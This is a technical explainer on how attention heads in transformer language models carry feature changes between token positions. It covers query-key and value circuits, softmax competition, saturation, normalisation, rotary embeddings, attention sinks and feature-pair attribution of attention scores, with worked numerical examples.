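# How attention heads carry feature changes from one token position to another in transformers

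## How a transformer moves information between words

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next word or word-piece. Good predictions often depend on words far back in the text, so the network needs a way to move information between words. In a standard transformer, only components called attention heads do this. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks, have therefore studied attention heads extensively, including how a change in a model's internal state at one word alters its state at another.

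A capable model continues the text "Alice owns the violin and Omar owns the kite. The kite belongs to" with "Omar". It makes this prediction from its state at the last word, "to". Nothing in that word identifies Omar, so the name has to reach that position from eight tokens earlier.

### Positions, the residual stream and the two kinds of layer

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. If each word and the full stop count as one token, the example has fourteen token positions, with the first "Omar" at position 6 and "to" at position 14. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that may have hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the model's internal state at that position. Every layer adds its output to the residual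 stream, and later layers read from it.

Much of the vocabulary here comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). It describes the residual stream as a communication channel because the stream does no processing of its own. The stream is only the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. The stream at a position can also hold information about other tokens. By the end of the example, the stream at "to" presumably contains something that stands for Omar.

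A transformer alternates between MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers and attention layers. An MLP layer takes the residual stream at one position, multiplies it by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result back at the same position. It does this separately at each of the fourteen positions, with the same weights, and never combines numbers from different positions. At "kite", an MLP layer could add that kites fly, but it could add that Omar owns this one only if information about the ownership had already reached that position. An attention layer contains several heads working in parallel. Each head computes its output at one position from the residual streams at several positions, then adds that output to the stream at the one position.

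Everything else in the network (the initial token vectors, the normalisation steps, the final conversion of a vector into next-token probabilities) also operates on one position at a time. Without the heads, the example would become fourteen separate computations. Elhage and colleagues describe a model with no layers, which can learn only which token tends to follow the present one. Adding MLP layers would improve its guess, but it would still be guessing from "to" alone. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) make the same point about the features described below in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Features at different positions interact only through attention, while features at the same position can also affect one another directly.

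Information can also travel through the text a model writes, because each token it produces becomes part of its next input. Experimenters have to block this route. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, tested whether a model can report a change that experimenters make to its internal state. They scored only the first position of each answer, so that the model could not use its own earlier words as evidence.

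Within a single run, information moves only from earlier positions to later ones. A language model learns by predicting each next token, and it would learn nothing useful if it could see that token in advance, so the designers let each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. A change at "Omar" in position 6 can reach positions 7 to 14 but never positions 1 to 5. The change also moves only up through the layers, since a head in layer 20 cannot affect anything in layer 10. These limits restrict where a model can store a fact about the text. It cannot record at position 1 that Alice owns the violin, because the word "violin" comes three positions later. The earliest position that can hold this fact is "violin" itself.

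### Queries, keys, values and attention weights

Call the position that a head is writing to the reading position, $i$, and any position it may read from a source position, $j$. Let $x_i$ and $x_j$ be the residual streams there. The head has learned matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, and uses them to compute a query at the reading position, and a key and a value at each source:

$$q_i = W_Q\,x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K\,x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V\,x_j$$

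The monograph *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) glosses the query as the information that position $i$ seeks, the key as what position $j$ offers, and the value as the content that actually moves. These are helpful metaphors for three short vectors, often of 64 or 128 numbers. "Seeking" comes down to a dot product: multiply the query and the key entry by entry, add up the results, and a large total counts as a match. Dividing by the square root of the vectors' length $d$ gives the attention score:

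$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Without that division, scores would tend to grow with the length of the vectors, and training would stall because the next step would hardly respond to small adjustments. The next step is softmax, which turns the scores of one reading position into attention weights:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

The weights are all positive and sum to 1. The limit $m \le i$ in the sum is the forward-only rule again, since no later position enters it. Finally the head adds up the values in proportion to their weights and multiplies by a fourth matrix, $W_O$, which converts the result back to the size of the residual stream:

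$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

Suppose that at "to" one head gives "Omar" a score of 4, "Alice" a score of 2 and each of the other twelve positions a score of 0. The exponentials of these scores are about 54.6, 7.4 and 1, and the total across all positions is about 74. "Omar" receives 74% of the attention, "Alice" 10%, and the other positions a little over 1% each. The head writes a blend of information from these positions at "to", in the same proportions. Because the shares must sum to 1, the weight on "Omar" also depends on every other score, which complicates its response to a changed feature.

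### The QK and OV circuits

Queries, keys and values are intermediate results. Substituting their definitions into the formulas leaves only the residual streams and two products of matrices:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^{\top}\,(W_Q^{\top} W_K)\,x_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad h_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\,(W_O W_V)\,x_j$$

Elhage and colleagues call the part of the head built on the first product the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The part built on the second product is the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes once it attends there. They stress that choosing the source and processing its content are separable functions.

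This separation limits what a head can do. Elhage and colleagues point out that in a model with a single attention layer, a head that makes "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. The QK circuit can make both "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", but the OV circuit processes "keep" the same way whichever word attends to it, so it makes "mind" and "bay" more likely after both words.

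The formulas omit the biases and normalisation steps of real models. Many current models use rotary position embeddings, which, as Kamath and colleagues note, alter the query and key transformations according to position, so the score also depends on position information that is not in the residual stream. The two circuits still have separate roles, but both circuits take the same vector $x_j$ as input. One change at "Omar" may therefore alter the attention that token receives, the content it supplies, or both.

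### Features and how researchers find them

Interpretability researchers describe changes in the residual stream, a vector of several thousand numbers, in terms of features. A feature is a direction in a model's activations (sometimes a small subspace) that represents a recognisable property, such as "a person's name" or "owner of something". The further the activation vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the feature is active. Researchers use features rather than single neurons because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A model can hold more features than its vectors have entries by letting the directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

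The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. This is a small network that researchers train separately on a large sample of the model's activations. It learns a dictionary of directions $u_f$, usually many more than the activation has entries, and rewrites each activation $x$ as

$$x = b + \sum_f a_f\,u_f + \varepsilon$$

where $a_f$ is the strength of feature $f$, $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the dictionary fails to capture. Training rewards a small error and also penalises the use of many features at once, so that for any given token nearly all the strengths are zero. The hope is that the few that remain correspond to properties a person can recognise. Nothing in the procedure guarantees it, and the labels come afterwards, from looking at the texts in which a feature is active. For the study in *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams*,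 which took a dictionary of about 16,000 features from one layer of Google's Gemma 2, another language model had already written the descriptions.

How far such a label can be trusted has to be tested. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reviews the best-known case, a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature that Anthropic researchers found in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature was active for descriptions of the bridge in several languages and for pictures of it, and reached its highest values only when the bridge was present, so it was both sensitive and specific. The researchers had to intervene on the feature to show that the model uses it.

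Directions can also be computed without an SAE. Zou and colleagues took a model's activation at the end of the request "Tell me about [concept]", subtracted the average over ordinary English words, and used the difference. When they inserted such a vector at one of ten marked positions, three models named the right position in 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing. With random vectors of the same size, the models scored below 10%, so their success depended on the direction of the change and not only its size.

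### Four ways to intervene

An attention pattern, or a feature that activates at the right moment, is only correlational evidence. Researchers test causation by altering the model partway through a run, and most of the evidence on attention heads comes from four techniques for doing this.

Activation patching replaces an internal activation in one run with its value from another run. A researcher could run the model on the original example, then again with the two names swapped. They could then copy one head's output from the second run into the first and check whether the answer shifts from "Omar" towards "Alice".

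Steering adds a feature direction to a model's activations during a run, or scales one already present, without changing the input text. When researchers held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude 3 Sonnet about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge.

Attention knockout stops one token position from attending to another, typically by setting the attention score to minus infinity so that softmax gives it a weight of zero. If the model still produces the answer when no head at "to" can attend to "Omar", the name must have reached "to" through some other position.

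Freezing attention weights means recording them in one run and reusing them in a second run where something else has changed. The heads then attend to the same positions as before, with the same weights, so any effect that still passes from one position to another must come from a change in the information they carry.

### What it means to call a head a router

Calling a head a "router" means that its QK circuit selects one source position over the others and its OV circuit passes on content already there, without computing the answer itself. In the example, a head at "to" would be a router if it attended to "Omar" rather than "Alice" and passed on the name mostly unchanged. A head that attended to "small" and wrote "large" would not be a router, because it would be doing part of the computation.

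In a text like this, the answer is largely settled once the head attends to Omar. The head compares the query with the keys, but earlier components had to build a query at "to" that matches Omar's key better than Alice's. Calling the head a router attributes the harder part of the work to those components.

In each of their three models, Zou and colleagues found one or two heads in a later layer that helped determine which of ten positions the model reported. They called these router heads. Replacing the heads' outputs with those from an undisturbed run made the reports less accurate. They then inserted a concept at one position and forced the router heads to attend to a different one. On average across versions of the task, the models most often reported the position the heads were forced to attend to, though the effect was weaker and less consistent in Gemma-3-12B than in the other two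 models.

In that experiment, the router heads attended mainly to the token just after the altered one. Under the rules above, they could respond to the change only if an earlier head had already moved some information about it to a later position. So even a head that is fairly called a "router" may perform only the last step in moving the information.

Many heads do not select a particular source position. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) reports one such head in the first layer of a model trained on walks across a grid. Its attention is almost uniform over all the positions so far, so it moves information between positions by outputting roughly the average of everything before it. The paper still calls the QK side of any head its "attention-routing" component, which is common usage and a weaker claim than saying the head selects a source.

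"Routing" has two other technical senses. *The Routing and Filtering Structure of Attention* (2026) splits a head's table of scores into a symmetric part, in which any two tokens score each other equally, and a directional remainder, which it calls routing. This describes only the scores, not what the head carries. In mixture-of-experts models, the router is a separate component that decides which of several MLP blocks will process a token, and it doesn't move information between positions.

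## The routes by which a changed feature reaches another position

Suppose an experimenter strengthens one feature at "Omar" in the kite example by adding $c\,u$ to the residual stream there, where $u$ is the feature's direction and $c$ is a small number. Each head in the next layer computes a key and a value from the altered vector. If we ignore normalisation, the key changes by $c\,W_K u$ and the value by $c\,W_V u$. $W_K$ and $W_V$ each reduce thousands of numbers to about a hundred, and they discard different information. A feature can therefore have a strong effect on a head's keys and almost none on its values, or the reverse.

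### Splitting the change into four terms

Take the reading position as given and leave it out of the notation. Source $j$ then has key $k_j$, value $v_j$, score $s_j$ and attention weight $\alpha_j$, while $q$ is the query and $h$ is the vector that the head writes. A prime marks a quantity after the change, and $\Delta$ stands for the new value minus the old one. Zou and colleagues split the change in each score, and the change in the output, into two parts:

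$$\Delta s_j = \frac{q'\cdot\Delta k_j \;+\; \Delta q\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \Delta h = W_O\sum_j \alpha'_j\,\Delta v_j \;+\; W_O\sum_j \Delta\alpha_j\,v_j$$

The first formula is the new score, $q'\cdot(k_j+\Delta k_j)/\sqrt{d}$, minus the old score, $(q'-\Delta q)\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}$, after the $q'\cdot k_j$ terms cancel. The second formula follows in the same way. Both are exact for changes of any size.

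The change in an attention score is the sum of a key-change term, the dot product of the new query and the change in the key, and a query-change term, the dot product of the change in the query and the old key. The change in the head's output is the sum of a value-change term, the changes in the values weighted by the new attention weights, and an attention-change term, the old values weighted by the changes in the attention weights.

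If the query and the key both change, part of the score change is the product $\Delta q\cdot\Delta k_j$, which can't be attributed to either change alone. Zou and colleagues choose to count it in the key-change term, and likewise count the product of weight change and value change in the value-change term. In Gemma-3-12B, the query moved by about a quarter of its length during their injection experiments, so the query-key product was too large to ignore.

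In the first attention layer after the change at "Omar", the query-change term is zero at every other position. The query at "to", for example, is computed from the residual stream at "to", which the change has not yet reached. Hankemeier and Schilling (2026) derive this formally in *Stochastic Parroting in Temporal Attention* for traffic-forecasting models, which use the same attention equations. A later head's query at "to" can differ only after an earlier head has written some effect of the change into the stream there. That difference alters the scores of all sources, including those where nothing has changed.

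### Competition between positions

Softmax turns the new scores into new weights. Zou and colleagues write the new weights in terms of the old ones:

$$\alpha'_j = \frac{\alpha_j\,e^{\Delta s_j}}{\sum_m \alpha_m\,e^{\Delta s_m}}$$

A change in attention scores multiplies each old weight by the exponential of its own score change, and the softmax then rescales the weights to sum to 1. If a changed query raises every score by the same amount, the common factor cancels and the head's attention weights stay the same.

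For small changes, the derivative of softmax gives the rate at which the weight of source $j$ responds to the score of source $k$:

$$\frac{\partial \alpha_j}{\partial s_k} = \alpha_j\,(\delta_{jk} - \alpha_k)$$

Here $\delta_{jk}$ is 1 if $j$ and $k$ are the same source and 0 otherwise. As source $k$'s score rises, its own weight $\alpha_k$ rises at the rate $\alpha_k(1-\alpha_k)$, and every other weight $\alpha_j$ falls at the rate $\alpha_j\alpha_k$, as *Self-Adjust Softmax* (2025) sets out.

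A feature at one position can therefore change how much a head at a second position reads from a third. If the head at "to" gives "Omar" a higher score, it reads less from "Alice". This changes what "Alice" contributes at "to", even though the residual stream at "Alice", which comes earlier in the text, is unchanged.

Multiplying these rates by the values and adding them up gives the effect of one score on the head's output:

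$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial s_k} = \alpha_k\,W_O\,(v_k - \bar v), \qquad \bar v = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$$

Raising the score for source $k$ moves the output from the current blend $\bar v$ towards $v_k$. If $v_k$ already equals $\bar v$, raising the score doesn't change the output. *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) derives an expression of the same form for how training adjusts scores: a weight times the difference between a source's own term and the weighted average.

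The key and value routes now fit into one formula. For a small feature change $c\,u$ at source $k$, with the query still unchanged,

$$\Delta h \approx \alpha_k\,W_O\left[\,c\,W_V u \;+\; (v_k-\bar v)\,\frac{q\cdot c\,W_K u}{\sqrt{d}}\,\right]$$

This is the derivative that Hankemeier and Schilling compute, applied to a single feature direction. The first part is the value route and the second is the key route. Both parts include the factor $\alpha_k$, so a head with an attention weight of 1% on "Omar" responds only faintly to a small change there, whichever route the change takes. Hankemeier and Schilling also show that the average influence of one source on another position shrinks in inverse proportion to sequence length, because the weights must sum to 1. This average is a poor guide to heads that put nearly all their weight on one source.

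### The routes in numbers

In a simple example, three source positions have scores 2, 1 and 0 and scalar values 1, −1 and 0. We leave out $W_O$, so the output is the weighted sum of the values.

| Case | Attention weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.42 |
| Add 2 to the second score | 0.259, 0.705, 0.035 | −0.45 |
| Change the second value to −2 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.18 |
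| Both | 0.259, 0.705, 0.035 | −1.15 |

Adding 2 to the second score flips the sign of the output, although no value has changed. The second source now receives 71% of the attention. The weights on the other two sources each fall to 39% of what they were, so their ratio stays the same.

Changing only the second value moves the output by −0.24, the change in the value (−1) times the attention weight on it (0.245). Making both changes together moves the output by −1.57, which is −0.46 beyond the sum of their separate effects (−0.87 and −0.24). The extra −0.46 arises because the second source now has both an altered value and a larger attention weight.

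The formulas of Zou and colleagues split the −1.57 into −0.87 from attention and −0.71 from values (the parts don't quite add up because of rounding). Measuring the value change at the old weights and the attention change at the new values instead gives −1.33 from attention and −0.24 from values. Both splits are exact before rounding, but attention's share of the effect is 55% under the first convention and 84% under the second, so the share is meaningful only when the convention is known.

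The derivative gives a fair approximation here. The rate for the second score is 0.245 × (−1 − 0.42), or about −0.35, which predicts a change of −0.70, while the true change is −0.87. For the third source, the rate is 0.090 × (0 − 0.42), or about −0.04. Although that source's value is zero, raising its score still lowers the output because the extra weight comes mostly from the first source.

### Saturation

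If the first score is 10 and everything else is as in the original case, the first source takes 99.98% of the attention and the output is 0.9997. Adding 2 to the second score still multiplies its exponential by 7.4, but the second source's weight starts at about 0.0001, so the output falls only to 0.9981. This change of 0.0016 is roughly 550 times smaller than the 0.87 change that the same increase in score caused before.

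When one source has nearly all of a head's attention, small changes in the attention scores barely change the attention weights. The derivative of a softmax weight with respect to a score is, up to sign, either the product of two different weights or a weight times one minus itself, and both approach zero as one weight approaches 1. *Echo* (2026) includes a proof that if one source has all the attention, the derivative of the head's output with respect to its query is exactly zero. Heads at or near this limit are also hard to train, since training relies on the same derivatives.

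Saturation blocks the effects of only small changes in score. Adding 9 to the second score instead of 2 would make it equal to the first, and the output would drop from 1 to about 0. Attribution methods that extrapolate from gradients miss the effects of such large changes.

Through the value route, by contrast, a head with 99.98% of its attention on the first source passes on almost all of any change in that source's value and almost none of a change in the others. A saturated head can therefore carry a changed feature faithfully while its attention pattern stays the same.

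### Normalisation

The formulas so far treat the key and value as direct products of a matrix and the residual stream. In real models a normalisation step comes first. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, set out the version in Meta's Llama models, whose design strongly influenced later open models. Before each attention layer, RMSNorm rescales the vector at every position to a fixed length:

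$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \sqrt{D}\,\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}$$

where $D$ is the number of entries in $x$. The direction of the vector survives and its length does not.

Strengthening one feature therefore weakens all the others. If the residual stream at "Omar" has length 10 and an experimenter adds a feature of size 5 at right angles to it, the length grows to about 11.2, and rescaling then leaves the original content 11% weaker. This can change the key even if $W_K$ ignores the new feature. Under very strong steering, the position's original content nearly disappears from the head's input. A feature of size 50 would already make up 98% of the new vector's length, so doubling it would add almost nothing.

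The splits of Zou and colleagues avoid this difficulty because they use the keys, queries and values that the head computed, after all such steps. However, they don't identify which features caused the change. A breakdown by pairs of features has to account for the rescaling, and the one in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) relies on an approximation for normalisation.

### Distance and rotary embeddings

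The score also depends on how far apart the two positions are. Most current models do this with rotary position embeddings, which *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) lists as the most common method for standard attention and its grouped-query variant. The model groups the entries of each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and turns the arrow by an angle equal to the token's position times a speed fixed for that pair. *AdaRoPE* (2026) gives the speeds as $\theta_f = b^{-2f/d}$ for pair $f = 0, 1, 2, \dots$, with $b$ typically 10,000.

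If the query's arrow and the key's arrow both turn, their dot product depends only on the difference between the two angles, and hence on the distance between the tokens. With the reading position $i$ back in the notation, the score becomes

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^{\top} R_{j-i}\,k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $R_{j-i}$ is the rotation for that distance.

In a head with 128 entries per vector, the fastest pair turns by one radian per token and the slowest by about a ten-thousandth of a radian. Suppose a feature at the source produces a key arrow that points the same way as the query's arrow before any turning. In the fastest pair, its contribution to the score is proportional to 1 at distance zero, 0.54 at one token and −0.99 at three tokens. In the slowest pair, it is still 0.99 at a thousand tokens. If the head matches the feature through fast pairs, the same feature change can therefore raise the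 score at one distance and lower it at another. Matching through slow pairs gives nearly the same effect at any distance in a moderately long text.

Position multiplies the match between contents rather than simply adding to it, as *Momentum Attention* (2026) emphasises, so there is no separate position score to subtract. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) deals with this by writing out the QK circuit separately for each offset between the two tokens. *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) instead uses a head's average query and average key to follow how each pair's contribution changes as the distance grows. According to the paper, this fails for vectors far from the average, many of which belong to tokens that attract attention for reasons unrelated to their content.

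Values do not rotate. Distance affects the value route only through the attention weight.

### Attention sinks

Softmax forces a head to distribute all of its attention even when no source holds anything relevant. In trained language models, the surplus usually goes to the first token, which is often just a marker for the beginning of the text. A token that collects surplus attention this way is called an attention sink. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 80% of all attention in a typical prompt to Llama 405B went to the first token. Qiu and colleagues measured an average of 46.7% in a model with 15 billion parameters, and 83% in one of its layers (quoted in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, 2026).

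A head that attends mostly to the first token writes very little, because that token's value vector is small. Barbero and colleagues studied a first-layer head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and to the start marker otherwise. The start marker had the smallest value vector in the text, and the apostrophe had the largest. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports the same pattern in a range of models, with value vectors at the attention sink 3 to 10 times smaller than is typical for the same head.

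If the sink's value is close to zero, its weight sets how strongly the head writes. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) expresses the output as the blend that the other sources would have produced on their own, multiplied by one minus the sink's weight. With 80% of attention on the sink, the head writes that blend at a fifth of full strength. Suppose a changed feature at the reading position alters the query so that the sink's score drops by 4 and the other scores stay the same. The sink's weight falls to about 7%, and the head writes more than four times as strongly as before. This entire increase counts as attention change, although the relative weights of the sources with real content stay the same.

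#### Why heads need somewhere to rest

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that softmax models need an attention sink for some tasks. In his task, a model must output the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger token, and zero everywhere else. Any single-layer softmax model that does this with vanishing error must put nearly all its attention on the first token, the sink, at every position except the trigger. Attention on ordinary tokens would produce a zero output only if their values were close to zero, and then the head would have nothing to average at the trigger. For models with several layers, the proof guarantees only that a sink appears in at least one layer at some position.

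Ran-Milo also constructed a head that solves the task without a sink by replacing softmax with ReLU, which allows every weight to be zero. Because the weights no longer have to sum to 1, positions don't compete for attention. A smaller change keeps softmax but adds 1 to its denominator, which lets the weights sum to less than 1. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), this cut attention to the first token from 65% to 3.3%.

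Sun and colleagues trained a series of 7-billion-parameter models and found that they could suppress sinks without making the models worse at predicting text, for instance by giving each head a gate that can scale down its output. This is compatible with Ran-Milo's proof, since the gate gives a head another way to write nothing, which a plain softmax head lacks.

#### How the first token becomes a sink

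Sun and colleagues traced the usual mechanism in Llama and Qwen models, and normalisation is central to it. One or two early layers add very large values to a few entries of the first token's residual stream. This happens for over 98% of the vocabulary in each of the seven models they tested, so it depends more on the position than on the word. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention there applies the same fixed matrix in every text. After RMSNorm, the few large entries dominate the vector, and the heads receive nearly the same input whatever the token was. The first token's key is therefore nearly constant, and heads can learn queries that match it by default.

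Sinks can form without the huge entries, though. When Sun and colleagues added a second normalisation step after each layer, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, but the share of sinks barely changed (46.0% to 44.7%). Head size had a much larger effect. The sink share was 4.1% in models with 8 entries per query and 46.0% in models with 128, perhaps because a larger head has more room to keep the sink's key apart from all the others.

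This makes the first token an unusual place to alter features. If an ordinary-sized feature were added there once the huge entries are present, the rescaling would shrink it to almost nothing.

#### What sinks do to a feature change

Attention to the sink leaves less for other sources, and the weight $\alpha_k$ scales both routes, so sinks should dampen the spread of a changed feature. Barbero and colleagues tested this in Gemma 7B by replacing a single word, such as "greatest" with "best", and measuring how far the representations of the other tokens moved. The representations moved much more when the text lacked its start marker. Removing a marker that the model has learned to rely on may disturb it in other ways, so the comparison could overstate the effect, but the direction of the effect agrees with the formula. They argue that sinks serve to limit this spread, since deep models would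 otherwise blend token representations until they became indistinguishable.

It would be a mistake to assume that a sink always contributes nothing. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, distinguish heads that use the sink to write nothing from heads that use it to write the same vector at many positions. The attention patterns look identical, and only the values tell them apart. If a sink takes at least $1-\epsilon$ of the attention and the head's output is no longer than $\delta$, then the sink's value can be no longer than

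$$\frac{\delta + \epsilon V}{1-\epsilon}$$

where $V$ is the length of the longest value. With 95% of attention on the sink and an output at most a twentieth as long as $V$, the sink's value can be at most about a tenth of $V$. In a large image model, Fesser and colleagues found sinks with values under a fifth of the normal length, mainly in the early and middle layers, and sinks with values of ordinary length in deeper ones. Setting the value to zero made little difference for the first group and a clear difference for the second.

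Their evidence comes from image models, where every position can attend to every other, so a sink can gather information from the whole picture and pass it to other positions. *BOS Summary* (2026), which covers models that take both images and text, cites an analysis in which the sink also encodes global information that shapes the output. The first token in a forward-only text model cannot do this because it attends only to itself, so its value cannot reflect anything that comes later. If the text always opens with the same marker, a head attending to it draws on the same vector every time, and a changed feature elsewhere can alter only how much of that vector the head writes.

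## Which pairs of features make a head attend

An attention score is a single number, so a high score between "to" and "Omar" shows that the query and the key match, but not which properties of the two tokens produced the match. Researchers have found several ways to break the score down into contributions from pairs of features, with one feature at the reading position and one at the source position.

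### Multiplying out the score

The attention score is bilinear, meaning it is linear in the residual stream at either the reading position or the source when the other is held fixed. If each residual stream is a sum of parts, the score is therefore a sum of terms, one for each pair of a part at the reading position and a part at the source.

Kamath and colleagues use SAEs to supply the parts. They train one on the residual stream at each layer, so that the vector at either position becomes a sum of feature directions plus the constant $b$ and an error. Let $a_f$ and $a'_g$ be the feature strengths at the reading position and the source, and $\varepsilon_i$ and $\varepsilon_j$ the errors there. If $A$ stands for $W_Q^{\top}W_K$, multiplying out gives

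$$\sqrt{d}\,s_{ij} = \underbrace{\sum_{f,g} a_f\,a'_g\;u_f^{\top}A\,u_g}_{\text{feature pairs}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_f a_f\,u_f^{\top}A\,b+\sum_g a'_g\,b^{\top}A\,u_g+b^{\top}A\,b}_{\text{terms with a bias}} \;+\; \underbrace{\varepsilon_i^{\top}A\,x_j+(x_i-\varepsilon_i)^{\top}A\,\varepsilon_j}_{\text{terms with an error}}$$

Kamath and colleagues call this breakdown QK attribution. The contribution of a feature pair is the product of the two features' strengths, which depend on the text, and the number $u_f^{\top}A\,u_g$, which depends only on the head and the dictionary. The contribution can be negative, which makes the head attend less to the source. If 50 features are active at each position, there are 2,500 feature pairs. Kamath and colleagues sort the pairs by the size of their contributions and read the descriptions of the features at the top.

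In this breakdown, strengthening feature $f$ at the reading position by $c$ changes the score by $c\,u_f^{\top}A\,x_j/\sqrt{d}$, the sum of that feature's matches with everything at the source. If nothing at the source matches the feature, the score stays the same. Changing a feature can therefore change where a head attends only if other positions hold features that match it.

Kamath and colleagues account for normalisation by first passing the feature directions through a linear approximation of it. With rotary embeddings, the matrix $A$ also includes the rotation for the distance between the tokens.

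### Aunt Sally

Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Anthropic's earlier method for tracing features held the attention weights fixed, so it showed that the name reached the last token from the first "Sally", but not why the heads attended to that token.

Kamath and colleagues picked the heads that carry the most of one feature's influence on another, as measured by head loadings. Using QK attribution, they found two kinds of match in these heads. One raises the attention score of any name, and the other raises the score of names of aunts and uncles in particular.

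They tested the second match by scaling the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally", but only inside the QK circuits of the chosen heads (roughly 3–10% of the heads in the model). Those heads' values, and everything else computed from "Sally", still used the original vector. Scaling a key-side feature scales every term of the attention score that contains it by the same factor. A factor of zero removes the feature's matches from the score, and a negative factor turns them into penalties.

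With these features removed, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead, so it still used the information that an aunt's name should follow. Since the experimenters did not change the values, the failure to retrieve "Sally" must have started with a change in where the steered heads attended. This is good evidence that the feature match matters, although it comes from one sentence in one model.

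Kamath and colleagues had to steer a surprisingly large number of heads. They suspect this is due to self-repair, in which later components compensate for a change to an earlier one. For example, if one head stops attending to "Sally", a head in a later layer may start. Their follow-up test supports this explanation. When they froze the attention weights of all the heads they were not steering, they needed to steer fewer than half as many to get the same effect.

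The match requires "Sally" to carry a feature for an aunt's name, but whether Sally is an aunt cannot be determined from the word alone. An earlier group of heads attends from "Sally" to the "Aunt" before it and writes a feature for "last token was Aunt" at "Sally". These heads attend to "Aunt" mainly because a "first name" feature in the query matches a "title preceding name" feature in the key, which is also active on words such as "Mr." This two-step arrangement is an example of induction. In a text with several titles, the heads would have to select the nearest one, but Kamath and colleagues did not study how position affects the match.

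### Two matches that add up

A head's attention score can combine several independent matches. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". In the heads responsible, a "Mary" feature in the query matches a "token after 'Mary'" feature in the key. Separately, "name of aunt/uncle" features in the query match the same kind of feature in the key. Kamath and colleagues found no strong contributions from pairs that mix the two matches, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt/uncle".

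With invented numbers, the contributions to the score of "Sue" might look like this:

| Query feature | Key: token after "Mary" | Key: name of aunt/uncle |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Name of aunt/uncle | 0.1 | 1.5 |

If the head compared a single property, each entry in the table would be one number for the query feature times one number for the key feature. The two rows would then be multiples of each other, and the two diagonals would have equal products. The products are 3.0 and 0.01, so the table has rank 2 and the head needs at least two separate pairs of directions.

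The two contributions add in the score, but the softmax exponentiates the score, so their effects on attention multiply. Suppose the text also contains another aunt, Sally, and another Mary with the surname Poppins. "Sally" has only the aunt match and scores 1.6, "Poppins" has only the "Mary" match and scores 2.1, and "Sue" has both and scores 3.7. If these are the only three sources, "Sue" receives 76% of the attention, "Poppins" 15% and "Sally" 9%. The head therefore behaves almost as if it required both matches.

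According to Kamath and colleagues, even two matches are a great simplification. They found several others in these heads, including one between the query-side bias and general name features on the key side. That term contains no query feature, so it raises the attention scores of names whatever features are present at the reading position. Changing those features can't remove it, but a strong enough competing match can outweigh it.

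### What a dictionary leaves out

The terms with $\varepsilon$ have no description. When Kamath and colleagues traced how Haiku answers a multiple-choice question, they had to stop at one point because error terms obscured the inputs from other tokens.

SAE features may also be the wrong units for describing a head, because ordinary SAE training doesn't use queries or keys. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) propose training the dictionary together with the attention features it should explain, in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*. They cite preliminary work in this direction by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, who ask readers to treat their results like those a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

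Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, avoid dictionaries altogether and work with the queries and keys themselves. The researcher first chooses a property and collects many queries, each with two keys. The positive key $k_+$ matches the query in that property and the negative key $k_-$ does not, while everything else about the two keys is as similar as possible. The method compares two averages:

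$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\!\left[q\,k_+^{\top}\right]-\mathbb{E}\!\left[q\,k_-^{\top}\right]$$

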